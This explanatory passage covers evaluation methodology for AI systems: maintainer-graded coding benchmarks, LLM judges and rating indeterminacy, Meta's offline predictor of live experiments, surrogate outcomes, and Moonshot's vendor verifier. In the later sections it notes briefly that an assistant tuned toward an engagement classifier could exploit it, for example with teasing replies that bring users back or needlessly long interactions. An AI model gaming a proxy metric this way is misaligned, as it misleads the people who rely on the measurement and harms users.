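One such benchmark is FrontierCode, from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that hidden tests and a maintainer's written rubric together grade each patch. Anthropic reported a score of 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the main set of version 1.1, according to CodeSOTA, a site that follows coding benchmarks. That score can't be compared with METR's 33%, because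 the tasks are different and no maintainer reads the FrontierCode patches. A rubric written in advance is still a stand-in for the maintainer's decision, though probably a closer one than tests alone.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with 100 tasks and also tests the grader itself. For every task, the reference solution must score 1 and the untouched code must score 0. Nearly half the tasks also include alternative solutions and deliberately lazy or adversarial patches, which the grader must classify correctly. The support company could test its judge the same way, using some conversations that contain a veiled promise of a refund and others that contain a harmless apology. Such controls catch the mistakes their designers thought of, so a sample of real decisions is still needed to find the rest.

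### What acceptance leaves out

A maintainer's decision on whether to accept work is also a stand-in if the company cares about what happens afterwards, and several 2026 studies suggest that it is an imperfect one.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 showed no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave the maintainers no evidence that the change had worked.

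Another measure is whether merged code later needs repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. When merged, the ones that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the others, so a more attentive maintainer might not have caught them. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had four models build on earlier patches and found that the models more often did worse when the earlier patch came from an agent rather than a human.

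The results differ by agent and by measure, however. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted how often projects reverted a merged change within 90 days. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex at about half the human rate and changes by Cognition's Devin at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. A project may repair a change without reverting it, so these results don't contradict the higher odds of a fix. They do show that a single correction from acceptance to later quality won't fit every agent's code.

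### When more than one rating is defensible

Carelessness doesn't fully explain why the maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way. For a patch that is nearly ready, both "accept" and "request changes" may be reasonable, but the maintainers could choose only one on the review form.

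Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater finds more than one answer defensible, because the instructions are vague or some context is missing. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of a different answer. It affects LLM judges as well as people. When raters must give only one answer, they have to choose among the defensible ones, and an LLM judge may choose differently from people.

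Suppose the assistant writes "we'll make sure you get your money back", and the company asks ten reviewers whether this is an improper promise. Three are sure it is, four are sure it is only a courtesy, and three find both readings reasonable. When forced to choose, the undecided three decide in the assistant's favour, so the conversation's official label becomes "pass" by 7 votes to 3.

Suppose one judge finds only "pass" reasonable, while a second finds both answers reasonable but picks "flag" when forced to choose. The official label is "pass", so only the first judge matches it. But if the company wants to catch any wording that most reviewers could reasonably read as a promise, the second judge is better, because it flags this conversation and six of the ten reviewers found "flag" reasonable.

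Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable, and comparing judges on those. For each answer, the evaluator takes the share of raters who included it, subtracts the judge's share and squares the result. The reviewers' shares here are 0.6 for "flag" and 0.7 for "pass". The first judge's are 0 and 1, and the second's are 1 and 1:

first judge: (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.7)² = 0.45

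second judge: (1 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.7)² = 0.25

The second judge has the smaller error, which fits the company's purpose. Forced choices can't show this, because a vote of 3 to 7 looks the same whether three reviewers were undecided or none were. The researchers prove that, under their model of how raters choose, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions specify what to do in every ambiguous case.

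The toxicity task described earlier shows the same reversal with real comments. Forced choices favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and response sets favoured Mistral Small. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method can select a judge up to 31% worse than the one their method selects. The size of the loss varies by task. On one test of logical inference, selecting by Cohen's kappa gave the same judge as selecting by the downstream measure. On a test of summary fluency, selecting by a common forced-choice measure gave GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

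An important weakness of these figures is that the researchers had to model the human response sets, because the human data contained only forced choices. They assumed various probabilities that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have found the positive one reasonable. They took the range of probabilities from the judges, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. In the refund example, that probability is 3 in 7 (43%). For fluency, the judges' values ran from 10% to 53%. The experiments show convincingly that judges break ties in different ways. How often real evaluations pick the wrong judge as a result depends on how people break ties, which the study didn't measure.

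The simplest remedy is a better instruction. The company can tell reviewers and judges to flag any phrase that a customer could reasonably take as a promise, or it can add a "maybe" option with a clear definition. If it already has many forced choices, it can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose judges almost as well as response sets for every item would.

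### Can a noisy judge still rank systems?

A common defence of LLM judges is that they don't need to be right about every reply. If a company only wants to know which of two assistants is better, the judge's mistakes should cancel out over thousands of replies.

This is correct for random error, and judges certainly have some. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges gave the same text different scores on different runs, and that in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. But a judge can also make errors that consistently favour one system, and averaging leaves those untouched:

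measured difference = true difference + difference in bias + random error

Only the last term shrinks as the sample grows. A judge that scores every system half a point too low does not change their ranking, because the bias cancels when the systems are compared.

Suppose reviewers would give assistant X an average of 7.0 for helpfulness and assistant Y 6.8. The judge's random error on a single reply has a standard deviation of 2 points. Assuming no other variation, the table shows how often the judge would correctly put X first. In the last column, the judge also gives Y an extra 0.5 points on every reply because Y's answers are longer.

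| Replies scored per assistant | Random error only | Random error and a bias towards Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost never |

A bigger sample would make the ranking reliable if the judge's errors were only random. But with the bias, the judge scores Y 0.3 points higher on average, so a bigger sample makes the wrong ranking more likely.

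A panel of model judges helps only if their biases differ. In a project by AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and the same models judged whether the feedback was right. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that most of the judges nearly always approved the feedback, whether or not it was correct. Combining their verdicts worked less well than correcting them with a small number of human labels.

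Such leniency doesn't always change a ranking. Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct feedback and 80% of incorrect feedback, and that X is correct 90% of the time and Y 70%. The judge approves 93.5% of X's feedback and 90.5% of Y's. X still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 3, so the company will need a larger sample to detect it. If Y's mistakes are more persuasive than X's and the judge approves 95% of them too, Y's score rises to 95% and the ranking reverses.

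METR's data may contain a real case of this. In a secondary analysis, METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Model | By the tests | By maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
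| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models', and because the tests don't measure code quality, they give an advantage to a model with that weakness. These estimates are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and the differences in the last column are only a few minutes. But if the pattern is real, adding more problems of the same kind would not correct GPT-5's rank. The company could check for a similar bias by having its reviewers read a sample from each assistant and comparing the judge's average error on X with its average error on Y.

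## Offline scores in place of live experiments

Suppose the company has ten drafts of the assistant's instructions and wants the one that keeps the most customers. It can test a draft with a randomised live experiment, giving each customer at random either the current assistant (the control) or a new version (the candidate) and comparing how many in each group stay. Reviewers can't settle this by reading conversations, because a conversation doesn't show who will leave. Random assignment should make the groups alike apart from the version they get, and a confidence interval around the difference in how many stay allows for the chance differences that remain.

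Live experiments need many customers. If 90% of customers normally stay, an experiment needs about 14,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point, and about 1.4 million to detect a change of a tenth of a point. Most changes to a digital subscription service affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect, according to Chou. Each experiment also takes time and uses customers who could have been in other experiments. Teams therefore want an offline score that they can compute before any customer uses a new version, so that they can choose which versions are worth testing.

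### How Meta predicts an experiment

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a predictor of this kind for a conversational assistant at Meta. The live result they want to predict is the change in user engagement over seven days. The procedure has four steps:

1. The candidate and the control each answer the same 4,832 prompts.
2. A classifier scores every reply. The researchers trained it on past conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours.
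3. The evaluator averages the scores for each version and subtracts the control's average from the candidate's. The difference is the raw score.
4. A formula converts the raw score into a predicted live effect.

The combined predictor is a weighted sum of four quantities that the team knows before the experiment starts. One is the raw score. Another, the tier term, records whether the capability tier of the candidate's underlying model is higher than, lower than or equal to the control's. The other two appear to be the formatting and length of the replies. The researchers chose this formula from 32 versions by testing them on past experiments, and then froze it.

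The prediction depends on three links. First, the label, a return within six hours, has to go with higher engagement over the week. It might not, since some users come back because the first answer didn't help. Second, the classifier was trained on replies from older versions of the assistant and has to give sensible scores to replies unlike any of those. Third, the test suite's prompts, the averaging and the formula have to preserve the differences that a live experiment would find among real users.

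When a prediction fails, the evaluator should check the label first, because better prompts won't help if returning within six hours is a poor sign of engagement. Li and colleagues tested only the whole chain, so their results don't establish that each link is sound.

### Calls, abstentions and wrong directions

Li and colleagues score the predictor using interval-aware decision agreement, which compares two intervals instead of two single numbers. The live result counts as a rise if its whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, a fall if the whole interval is below zero, and unresolved otherwise. To get the prediction's interval, the researchers draw a new random sample of the test prompts 10,000 times, recalculate the prediction each time and keep the middle 95% of the results. The predictor abstains if this interval includes zero and otherwise predicts a rise or a fall.

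| | Live rise | Live fall | Live result unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a rise | Correct | Wrong direction | Unconfirmed |
| Predicts a fall | Wrong direction | Correct | Unconfirmed |
| Abstains | Missed | Missed | Not counted |

Three figures summarise the table:

precision = correct calls / all calls

recall = correct calls / all live rises and falls

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all live rises and falls)

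In the main test, the combined predictor made 75 predictions, of which 58 were correct. The experiments showed 68 clear rises or falls, so its F1 was 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%.

An unconfirmed call may be right, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. A wrong-direction call is far worse, because it could lead a team to promote a version that does harm. F1 doesn't reflect this difference, since one wrong-direction call lowers it as much as one unconfirmed call and one miss together. Reports therefore need to give the number of wrong-direction calls alongside F1.

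The abstention rule is also less cautious than it seems, because the prediction's interval reflects only which prompts happened to be in the suite. It leaves out randomness in the replies and any error in the formula, so it isn't a likely range for the live effect.

### The results, and a reversal between tiers

Li and colleagues had 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. The first 286 include data they used to build the predictor, so the fair test is on two later batches, from experiments that began after they had frozen the predictor's formula.

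| Comparisons | Predictor | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 earlier | Raw score | 185 | 141 | 8 | 75.8% |
| 286 earlier | Combined | 187 | 155 | 2 | 82.9% |
| 90 in the first later batch | Raw score | 32 | 0 | 22 | 0% |
| 90 in the first later batch | Combined | 34 | 22 | 0 | 77.2% |
| 113 in the second later batch | Raw score | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| 113 in the second later batch | Combined | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |

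The raw score failed almost completely on later data, although the classifier hadn't changed. On the earlier data, it had looked like a reasonable stand-in for live experiments. It beat a rule that always predicted the more common direction, which scored 56.2%, and abstaining when unsure had cut its wrong-direction calls from 18 to 8.

The failures came from comparisons in which the candidate and control belonged to different model tiers. In all 22 such comparisons in the first later batch, the classifier predicted a large gain, but engagement fell. The second batch had 35 such comparisons, and the raw score made 31 calls in the wrong direction and one correct call. It remains unclear why the classifier scored these replies so highly when users engaged with them less.

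A few such cases were already in the older data. The raw score had done well on most of the earlier comparisons between tiers, but among the eight with the highest scores it produced seven calls, six of them in the wrong direction and none correct. The later batches contained many more comparisons of this kind. The 75.8% was an average over one mix of comparisons, so it fell when the mix changed.

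The combined predictor succeeded because of its tier term, which moves the prediction up or down by a fixed amount large enough to outweigh the classifier. When the researchers removed this term, all 22 predictions in the first batch pointed the wrong way again, while the tier term alone got all 22 directions right. The classifier was still useful elsewhere. On 84 of the earlier comparisons, the full formula reached an F1 of 87.3%, compared with 63.9% for the classifier alone and 48.2% for the tier term alone.

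The tier term corrects for a known bias but doesn't make the classifier better at judging replies, because it depends only on the tiers of the two models. If Meta's next model broke the historical pattern, the term would push the prediction for that model in the wrong direction, however good its replies were.

Most of the choices Meta wants help with are between versions in the same tier, such as two training checkpoints of one model or two sets of instructions. The evidence for these comparisons is much weaker. On the 78 same-tier comparisons in the second batch, the combined predictor scored 66.7% and the raw score 63.0%. When the researchers repeatedly resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so there may be no gain at all. Over both later batches, live results confirmed only 25 of the combined predictor's 54 same-tier calls. None of the other 29 was in the wrong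 direction, but a team that relied on these calls would often run an experiment on a version with no detectable effect.

None of the 58 calls with a clear live result was in the wrong direction. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a true error rate of 5% could produce no errors in 58 independent calls. These calls also weren't independent, since candidates in the same experiment often share a control group. The 113 comparisons came from only eight experiments, and the largest supplied 36 of them.

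The average F1 falls to 63.0% when each experiment counts equally. This somewhat understates the predictor's performance, because the scoring rule gives a zero to an experiment with a single comparison in which the predictor abstained and the live result was unresolved.

### Rival evaluators and the limits of the evidence

Meta teams already used other offline evaluators, both LLM judges and rule-based checks. Li and colleagues tested five of these against their own evaluator on 157 comparisons from seven experiments.

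| Evaluator | F1 |
|---|---|
| Combined predictor | 72.4% |
| Raw classifier score | 55.0% |
| Evaluator A | 46.7% |
| Evaluator B | 45.8% |
| Evaluator C | 43.9% |
| Evaluator D | 16.7% |
| Evaluator E | 0% |

The combined predictor's 25.7-point lead over the best rival is large, even allowing for the small number of experiments. The raw score's 8.3-point lead could be due to chance. The scores for A and B are approximate because the researchers recovered them from screenshots with text-recognition software.

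The comparison also favours the combined predictor because Li and colleagues fitted its formula to past live results but took the rivals' scores as teams normally used them. Giving evaluator A a formula with its own tier term might have closed much of the gap. The rivals' low scores in this comparison don't show that they measure quality poorly, since a better answer may not bring a user back sooner.

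Li and colleagues also explored how to build the test suite, using an LLM judge to find the point in each old conversation where a good reply would matter most. On 130 comparisons, 250 prompts chosen this way gave an F1 of 70.2%, while random sets of 250 averaged 49.5%. Continuing those 250 conversations for three turns with a simulated user raised the F1 to 79.8%, slightly above the result from scoring 5,000 prompts once. But they picked the best settings on the same data, and in a broader test, the benefit of extra turns could have been zero. These figures use a more lenient scoring rule than the main results.

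All the predictions preceded the experiments, but the researchers chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. They studied one assistant at one company and only candidates that reached a live experiment. If the predictor had led a team to discard a good version, no experiment would have revealed the mistake. The researchers recommend using the predictor to decide what to test first and leaving launch decisions to experiments and human review.

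An average score can hide opposite effects in different groups of users. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) simulated 30 experiments with data from a video app. An early engagement measure predicted the direction of the long-term effect in 29 of them, but a rule that always predicted a gain would also have been right 29 times. In 68% of the user groups examined, the early measure pointed the opposite way from the overall long-term effect.

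### How a surrogate can rise while the outcome falls

Engagement is itself often a stand-in. A company that wants people to keep their subscriptions may track time spent as a surrogate outcome, an earlier or easier measurement used in place of the one that matters. A change can increase time spent while driving subscribers away.

Suppose a subscription service with 1,000 users makes its home page busier. Most of the users would stay anyway, and they find more to watch. A smaller group was already thinking of leaving, and the new page puts them off.

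| | Users | Change in daily time spent | Additional users who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 900 | +10 minutes each | 0 |
| Wavering | 100 | −20 minutes each | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | +7 minutes on average | 10 |

Average time rises by (900 × 10 − 100 × 20) / 1,000 = 7 minutes, while retention falls by one percentage point. This is called the surrogate paradox, and it can happen even if spending more time never makes anyone leave. It happens here because the extra minutes went to people whose decision to stay didn't depend on them, while the people who lost minutes were those whose decision did. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) describe the same pattern for subscription services in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*.

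### When a surrogate is valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know a user's surrogate value, knowing which version the user had must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, version) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A surrogate index uses the time people spend each day to estimate how a new home page affects retention. A team learns from past users how retention depends on time spent, predicts each new user's retention, and compares the average predictions for the old and new pages. This relationship must be the same under both pages, so if 40 minutes a day predicts 95% retention under the old page, it must also predict 95% under the new one. The method needs each user's time and not just the group average, because ten more minutes for a heavy user may not make up for twenty fewer for a light one.

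A change breaks the condition if it affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. For example, a new cancellation button could lower retention without changing how long anyone watches.

The condition also fails when something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of free time, which makes people watch more and also more likely to keep subscribing. In the example of the busier home page, loyalty has the same effect. Suppose loyal and wavering users both used to spend about an hour a day. After the change, someone who spends 40 minutes is more likely than before to be a wavering user, so 40 minutes is now associated with lower retention. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the experimenter randomises which version users see, not how long they spend on it. A strong correlation between time and retention doesn't rule out either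 problem.

Medicine has a well-known example of the first kind of failure. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and that these can develop into a fatal rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this by counting deaths.

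*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The trial assigned 755 patients to one of them and 743 to a placebo, and stopped early after an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times the risk of death from a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9). According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but also caused deaths by disturbing the heart's rhythm.

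The paradox can occur without a harmful side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) discusses an invented heart drug that affects patients only by suppressing irregular beats. The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats by 62 percentage points, and suppression raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points on average. Yet the drug lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points. In 70% of patients, it suppresses irregular beats very well, but suppression hardly affects their outcomes. In the other 30%, suppression is vital, and the drug makes it less common.

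Yin and colleagues derive a test that can rule this out. The surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold, which researchers can calculate from earlier patients' outcomes and the new trial's surrogate data. For the invented drug the threshold is about 37 points, so an effect of 30 isn't enough. The basic version of the test assumes that the whole effect passes through the surrogate, which wasn't true of the drugs in CAST.

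### How much damage a partial failure does

Few surrogates satisfy Prentice's condition exactly, so evaluators need to know how much a small violation matters. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* tests this with simulated experiments on 10,000 users, a fifth of whom already have known final outcomes. The table shows the share of runs in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect, both for a surrogate index and for a method that uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions.

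| Share of the effect that bypasses the surrogate | Surrogate index | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 95.0% |

When the surrogate is valid, the surrogate index is much more precise than the corrected method. Its typical error was 2.8 times smaller than that of an estimate from the known outcomes alone, compared with 1.4 times smaller for the corrected method. But the index quickly became unreliable, and a statistical check for disagreement between the two methods flagged the 20% bypass in only about 13% of runs.

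A larger experiment helps only partly. With 100,000 users, the check caught the 20% bypass 79% of the time, but a bypass of about 3% was now enough to make the index's intervals unreliable, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

The same problem appeared in real data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, where the study used website visits as a surrogate for purchases. The emails brought more visitors, and visitors who had received an email were also slightly more likely to buy (6.4% against 5.4%). The index did not capture this second effect and underestimated the increase in purchases by 25%. Its interval contained the result from the full data in only 7% of trials, and the check raised a warning in 11%.

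The corrected method's intervals contained the true effect just 57% of the time when the effect of a change grew during the experiment and only the earliest users' outcomes were known. The method also needs some outcomes from the current experiment. A team using an offline predictor such as Meta's has none, because no user has been exposed to the candidate yet, so it has to assume that the relationship it found in past experiments still holds.

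A biased surrogate can still be useful for decisions. The same study simulated a company that runs 200 small experiments and launches whatever shows a significant gain. Relying only on the known outcomes, the company lost 83% of the benefit that perfect decisions would have brought, mostly by failing to launch good changes. With the surrogate index it lost 40%, assuming the surrogates were valid. When the surrogate gave the wrong direction of effect in 10% of experiments, the loss rose to 55%, and harmful launches rose from about 0.2 to more than 3 per 200 experiments. These results support using surrogates to choose what to test, but also show why Li and colleagues don't want theirs used to decide launches.

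### Why the highest score overstates the live effect

The company with ten drafts will probably test the one with the highest offline score. That draft is likely to be better than average, but part of its score is probably due to luck, as with the best of the 20 judge prompts described earlier.

Suppose the drafts' true effects on retention vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the offline score predicts each effect with random error. The winning draft would, on average, perform as follows.

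| Standard deviation of the score's error | Predicted gain of the top draft | Its true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 point | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 points | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |

As the score gets noisier, the top draft's predicted gain rises and its true gain falls. Adding candidates widens the gap. With 100 drafts and an error of 2 points, the predicted gain would be about 5.6 points and the true gain 1.1. Choosing by score is still worthwhile, because a draft picked at random would gain nothing on average, but the predicted gain is too inflated to use in a business plan.

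If the company knows how noisy its score is, it can shrink the prediction:

expected true gain = predicted gain × signal / (signal + noise)

Here signal is the variance of the true effects and noise is the variance of the score's errors. In the last row of the table, the multiplier is 1 / (1 + 4), or one fifth, which turns 3.4 into 0.7. A formula fitted to past experiments, like Meta's, makes much of this adjustment automatically, because it reflects how large the live effects were when scores were similar.

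Shrinking works only if the new candidates resemble the old ones, and an unusually high score often suggests that they don't. In the first of Meta's later batches, the 22 comparisons between tiers had raw scores of 0.43 to 0.71, while 90% of earlier scores for such comparisons were below 0.16. A team that chose the highest raw scores would have put these candidates first, but all of them lowered engagement. Shrinking would not have predicted those losses, because multiplying a predicted gain by a number between 0 and 1 still gives a predicted gain.

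Scoring the winner again on new prompts would correct for luck on the first set, but not for a fault in the classifier that the winner exploits. A draft that ends each reply by hinting at something it hasn't mentioned might bring users back within six hours but annoy them within a week, and would score well on any set of prompts. The risk grows if engineers revise the drafts repeatedly to raise the score, since each round favours whatever the classifier overrates. Li and colleagues warn that tuning an assistant towards their engagement measure can reward needlessly long interactions.

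Chou notes that live experiments also overstate their winners' performance, for the same reason, when they are too small. If the company tests its three best drafts and launches the one with the highest retention, that retention figure will be somewhat inflated too. To measure the launch's effect, the company can keep a random group of new customers on the old version for a while and compare them with new customers who get the winner.

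## Another model's output in place of a correct answer

Suppose the company builds its support assistant on Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so other firms can run copies and sell access to them. The company has tested its assistant on Moonshot's own service and wants to know whether a cheaper vendor's copy will behave the same way. It can check this without correct answers by sending the same requests to both services and comparing the replies.

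Evaluators without labels also compare models to find out how often the models are right. This use is harder to justify, because no model defines the right answer the way Moonshot's service defines how a faithful copy should behave.

### Checking a vendor's copy

A copy can behave differently even with identical weights, because vendors choose their own software and settings. Users complained that Kimi K2 was unreliable at tool calls, the structured messages in which a model asks other software to do something, such as look up an order. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests for this by sending 4,000 requests to each vendor and recording whether each reply ends in a tool call. The official service's reply to the same request serves as the answer key, and the score is F1, as in the Meta study:

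F1 = 2 × requests on which both call a tool / (vendor's tool calls + official tool calls)

Schema accuracy, a separate figure, is the share of a service's tool calls that fit the declared format, for example by including every required field. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025.

| Model | Service | Tool calls | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Official | 1,958 | Reference | 100% |
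| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | At least 73% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | At least 73% | 84.63% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| K2-0905 | Official | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| K2-0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

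Moonshot sets the threshold for an acceptable score at 73% for K2 Thinking and 80% for K2-0905, and gives exact scores only for vendors below it. NovitaAI and Chutes missed the threshold for K2 Thinking but met it for K2-0905, so a vendor's result for one model doesn't carry over to another.

Chutes did worse than its score suggests. Its copy of K2 Thinking called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, almost twice as often as the official service. A copy that called a tool on every request would score about 66%.

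### Why the official service disagrees with itself

The thresholds are far below 100% because the official service's own results vary from run to run. A language model picks each word partly at random, and on a borderline request it may search the web in one run and answer from memory in the next. When Moonshot AI ran its own service several times, the average F1 was 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2-0905. If two runs of K2 Thinking each make 1,958 tool calls, an F1 of 76% means they share about 1,490 of them and each makes about 470 that the other doesn't.

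A perfect copy would therefore also score about 76%, which is the test's noise ceiling. NovitaAI's 72.22% is only about 4 points below that ceiling, although it looks like a serious failure when compared with 100%.

A copy can score above the ceiling without being especially faithful. Suppose the official service calls a tool 80% of the time on each of a group of requests. One official run scored against another would get about 80%, while a copy that always called a tool would get 89%. A vendor could get this result by running the model with less randomness than Moonshot does. Sending each request several times and comparing how often each service calls a tool would expose the difference.

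### What a matching tool call leaves out

F1 measures only whether both services called some tool. If the official service looks up order 1182 and the vendor's copy cancels order 1128, the test counts a match, and both calls can pass the format check. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a separate implementation of the test, stores the contents of the official calls so that future metrics can compare them, but its current metrics don't. The test also ends after one reply, so it can't show whether the customer eventually got the refund. Because the test treats the official reply as correct, a copy loses points for skipping an unnecessary search that the official service made.

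vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a repair that shows how far the two measures can diverge. vLLM is open-source software for running language models. When an engineer first ran K2-0905 on it, the model produced only 218 usable tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official service. This was mainly because vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also garbled empty messages in the conversation history and discarded some valid calls because their identifiers had an unexpected format.

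After the repairs, the copy's F1 was 83.57%, almost exactly the official service's agreement with itself, but 318 of the copy's 1,325 tool calls (24%) still failed the format check. In some of these failures, the model had called tools that the request didn't offer. The official service has an extra component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them correctly may therefore still get a less reliable system than the one Moonshot sells.

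Moonshot replaced the test in 2026 with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark scores had come from people running the models with the wrong settings. The new verifier first checks that a vendor enforces the right settings, and runs the other tests only if the vendor passes. It keeps the tool-call test and adds benchmarks with correct answers, on which a vendor can compare its score with the official one.

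| Benchmark | Task | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Answering questions about images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | 98.4 |

The mathematics test is included because long answers reveal memory faults and losses of numerical precision that short ones don't. A programming benchmark, which Moonshot AI hasn't released, checks whether the copy can complete whole tasks. These additions cover much of what the tool-call test missed, though two services can still get the same average score while failing on different questions. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models and plans a public leaderboard.

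Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It has published half of the tool-call requests along with its own replies, so outsiders can repeat that part of the test. Vendors can also tune their systems to the published requests, which makes the unpublished half the better check.

### When the product changes and the model doesn't

The vendor tests send requests to an API, the interface through which other software uses a model. A product built on that API can get worse while the API stays the same. When Claude Code got worse in early 2026, Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, so tests run through the API would not have detected the problem.

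Anthropic's tests had a different result for each of the three changes behind the decline.

| Change | In effect | Result of tests before release | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | Users' complaints |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found | Users' complaints and over a week of investigation |
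| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality | A broader set of evaluations |

The tests did detect the effect of lower reasoning effort. Anthropic accepted a small loss of quality in return for speed, and users later told it that they preferred higher quality at lower speed. Better tests would not have settled which to choose, because that depended on what users value.

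The deletion fault went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that replays single requests, as the vendor test does, would also miss a fault that appears only after an idle hour. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 didn't.

The length instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to these instructions.

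The support company could make the same mistakes with its assistant. Testing a vendor's model through the API won't show what happens when a customer leaves the chat open over lunch and comes back to ask about the refund.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose the company has two models that label conversations and no reviewers to check them. Each model is right 80% of the time, though the company doesn't know this. On yes-or-no questions, two such models can agree on 60% to 100% of conversations, depending on how often they are wrong about the same ones. The table shows four possibilities for 1,000 conversations.

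| Overlap of mistakes | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| As much as chance predicts | 640 | 320 | 40 | 68% |
| Half of each model's mistakes | 700 | 200 | 100 | 80% |
| Complete | 800 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Agreement equals accuracy only in the third row. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the company would need reason to believe that its models share about half their mistakes.

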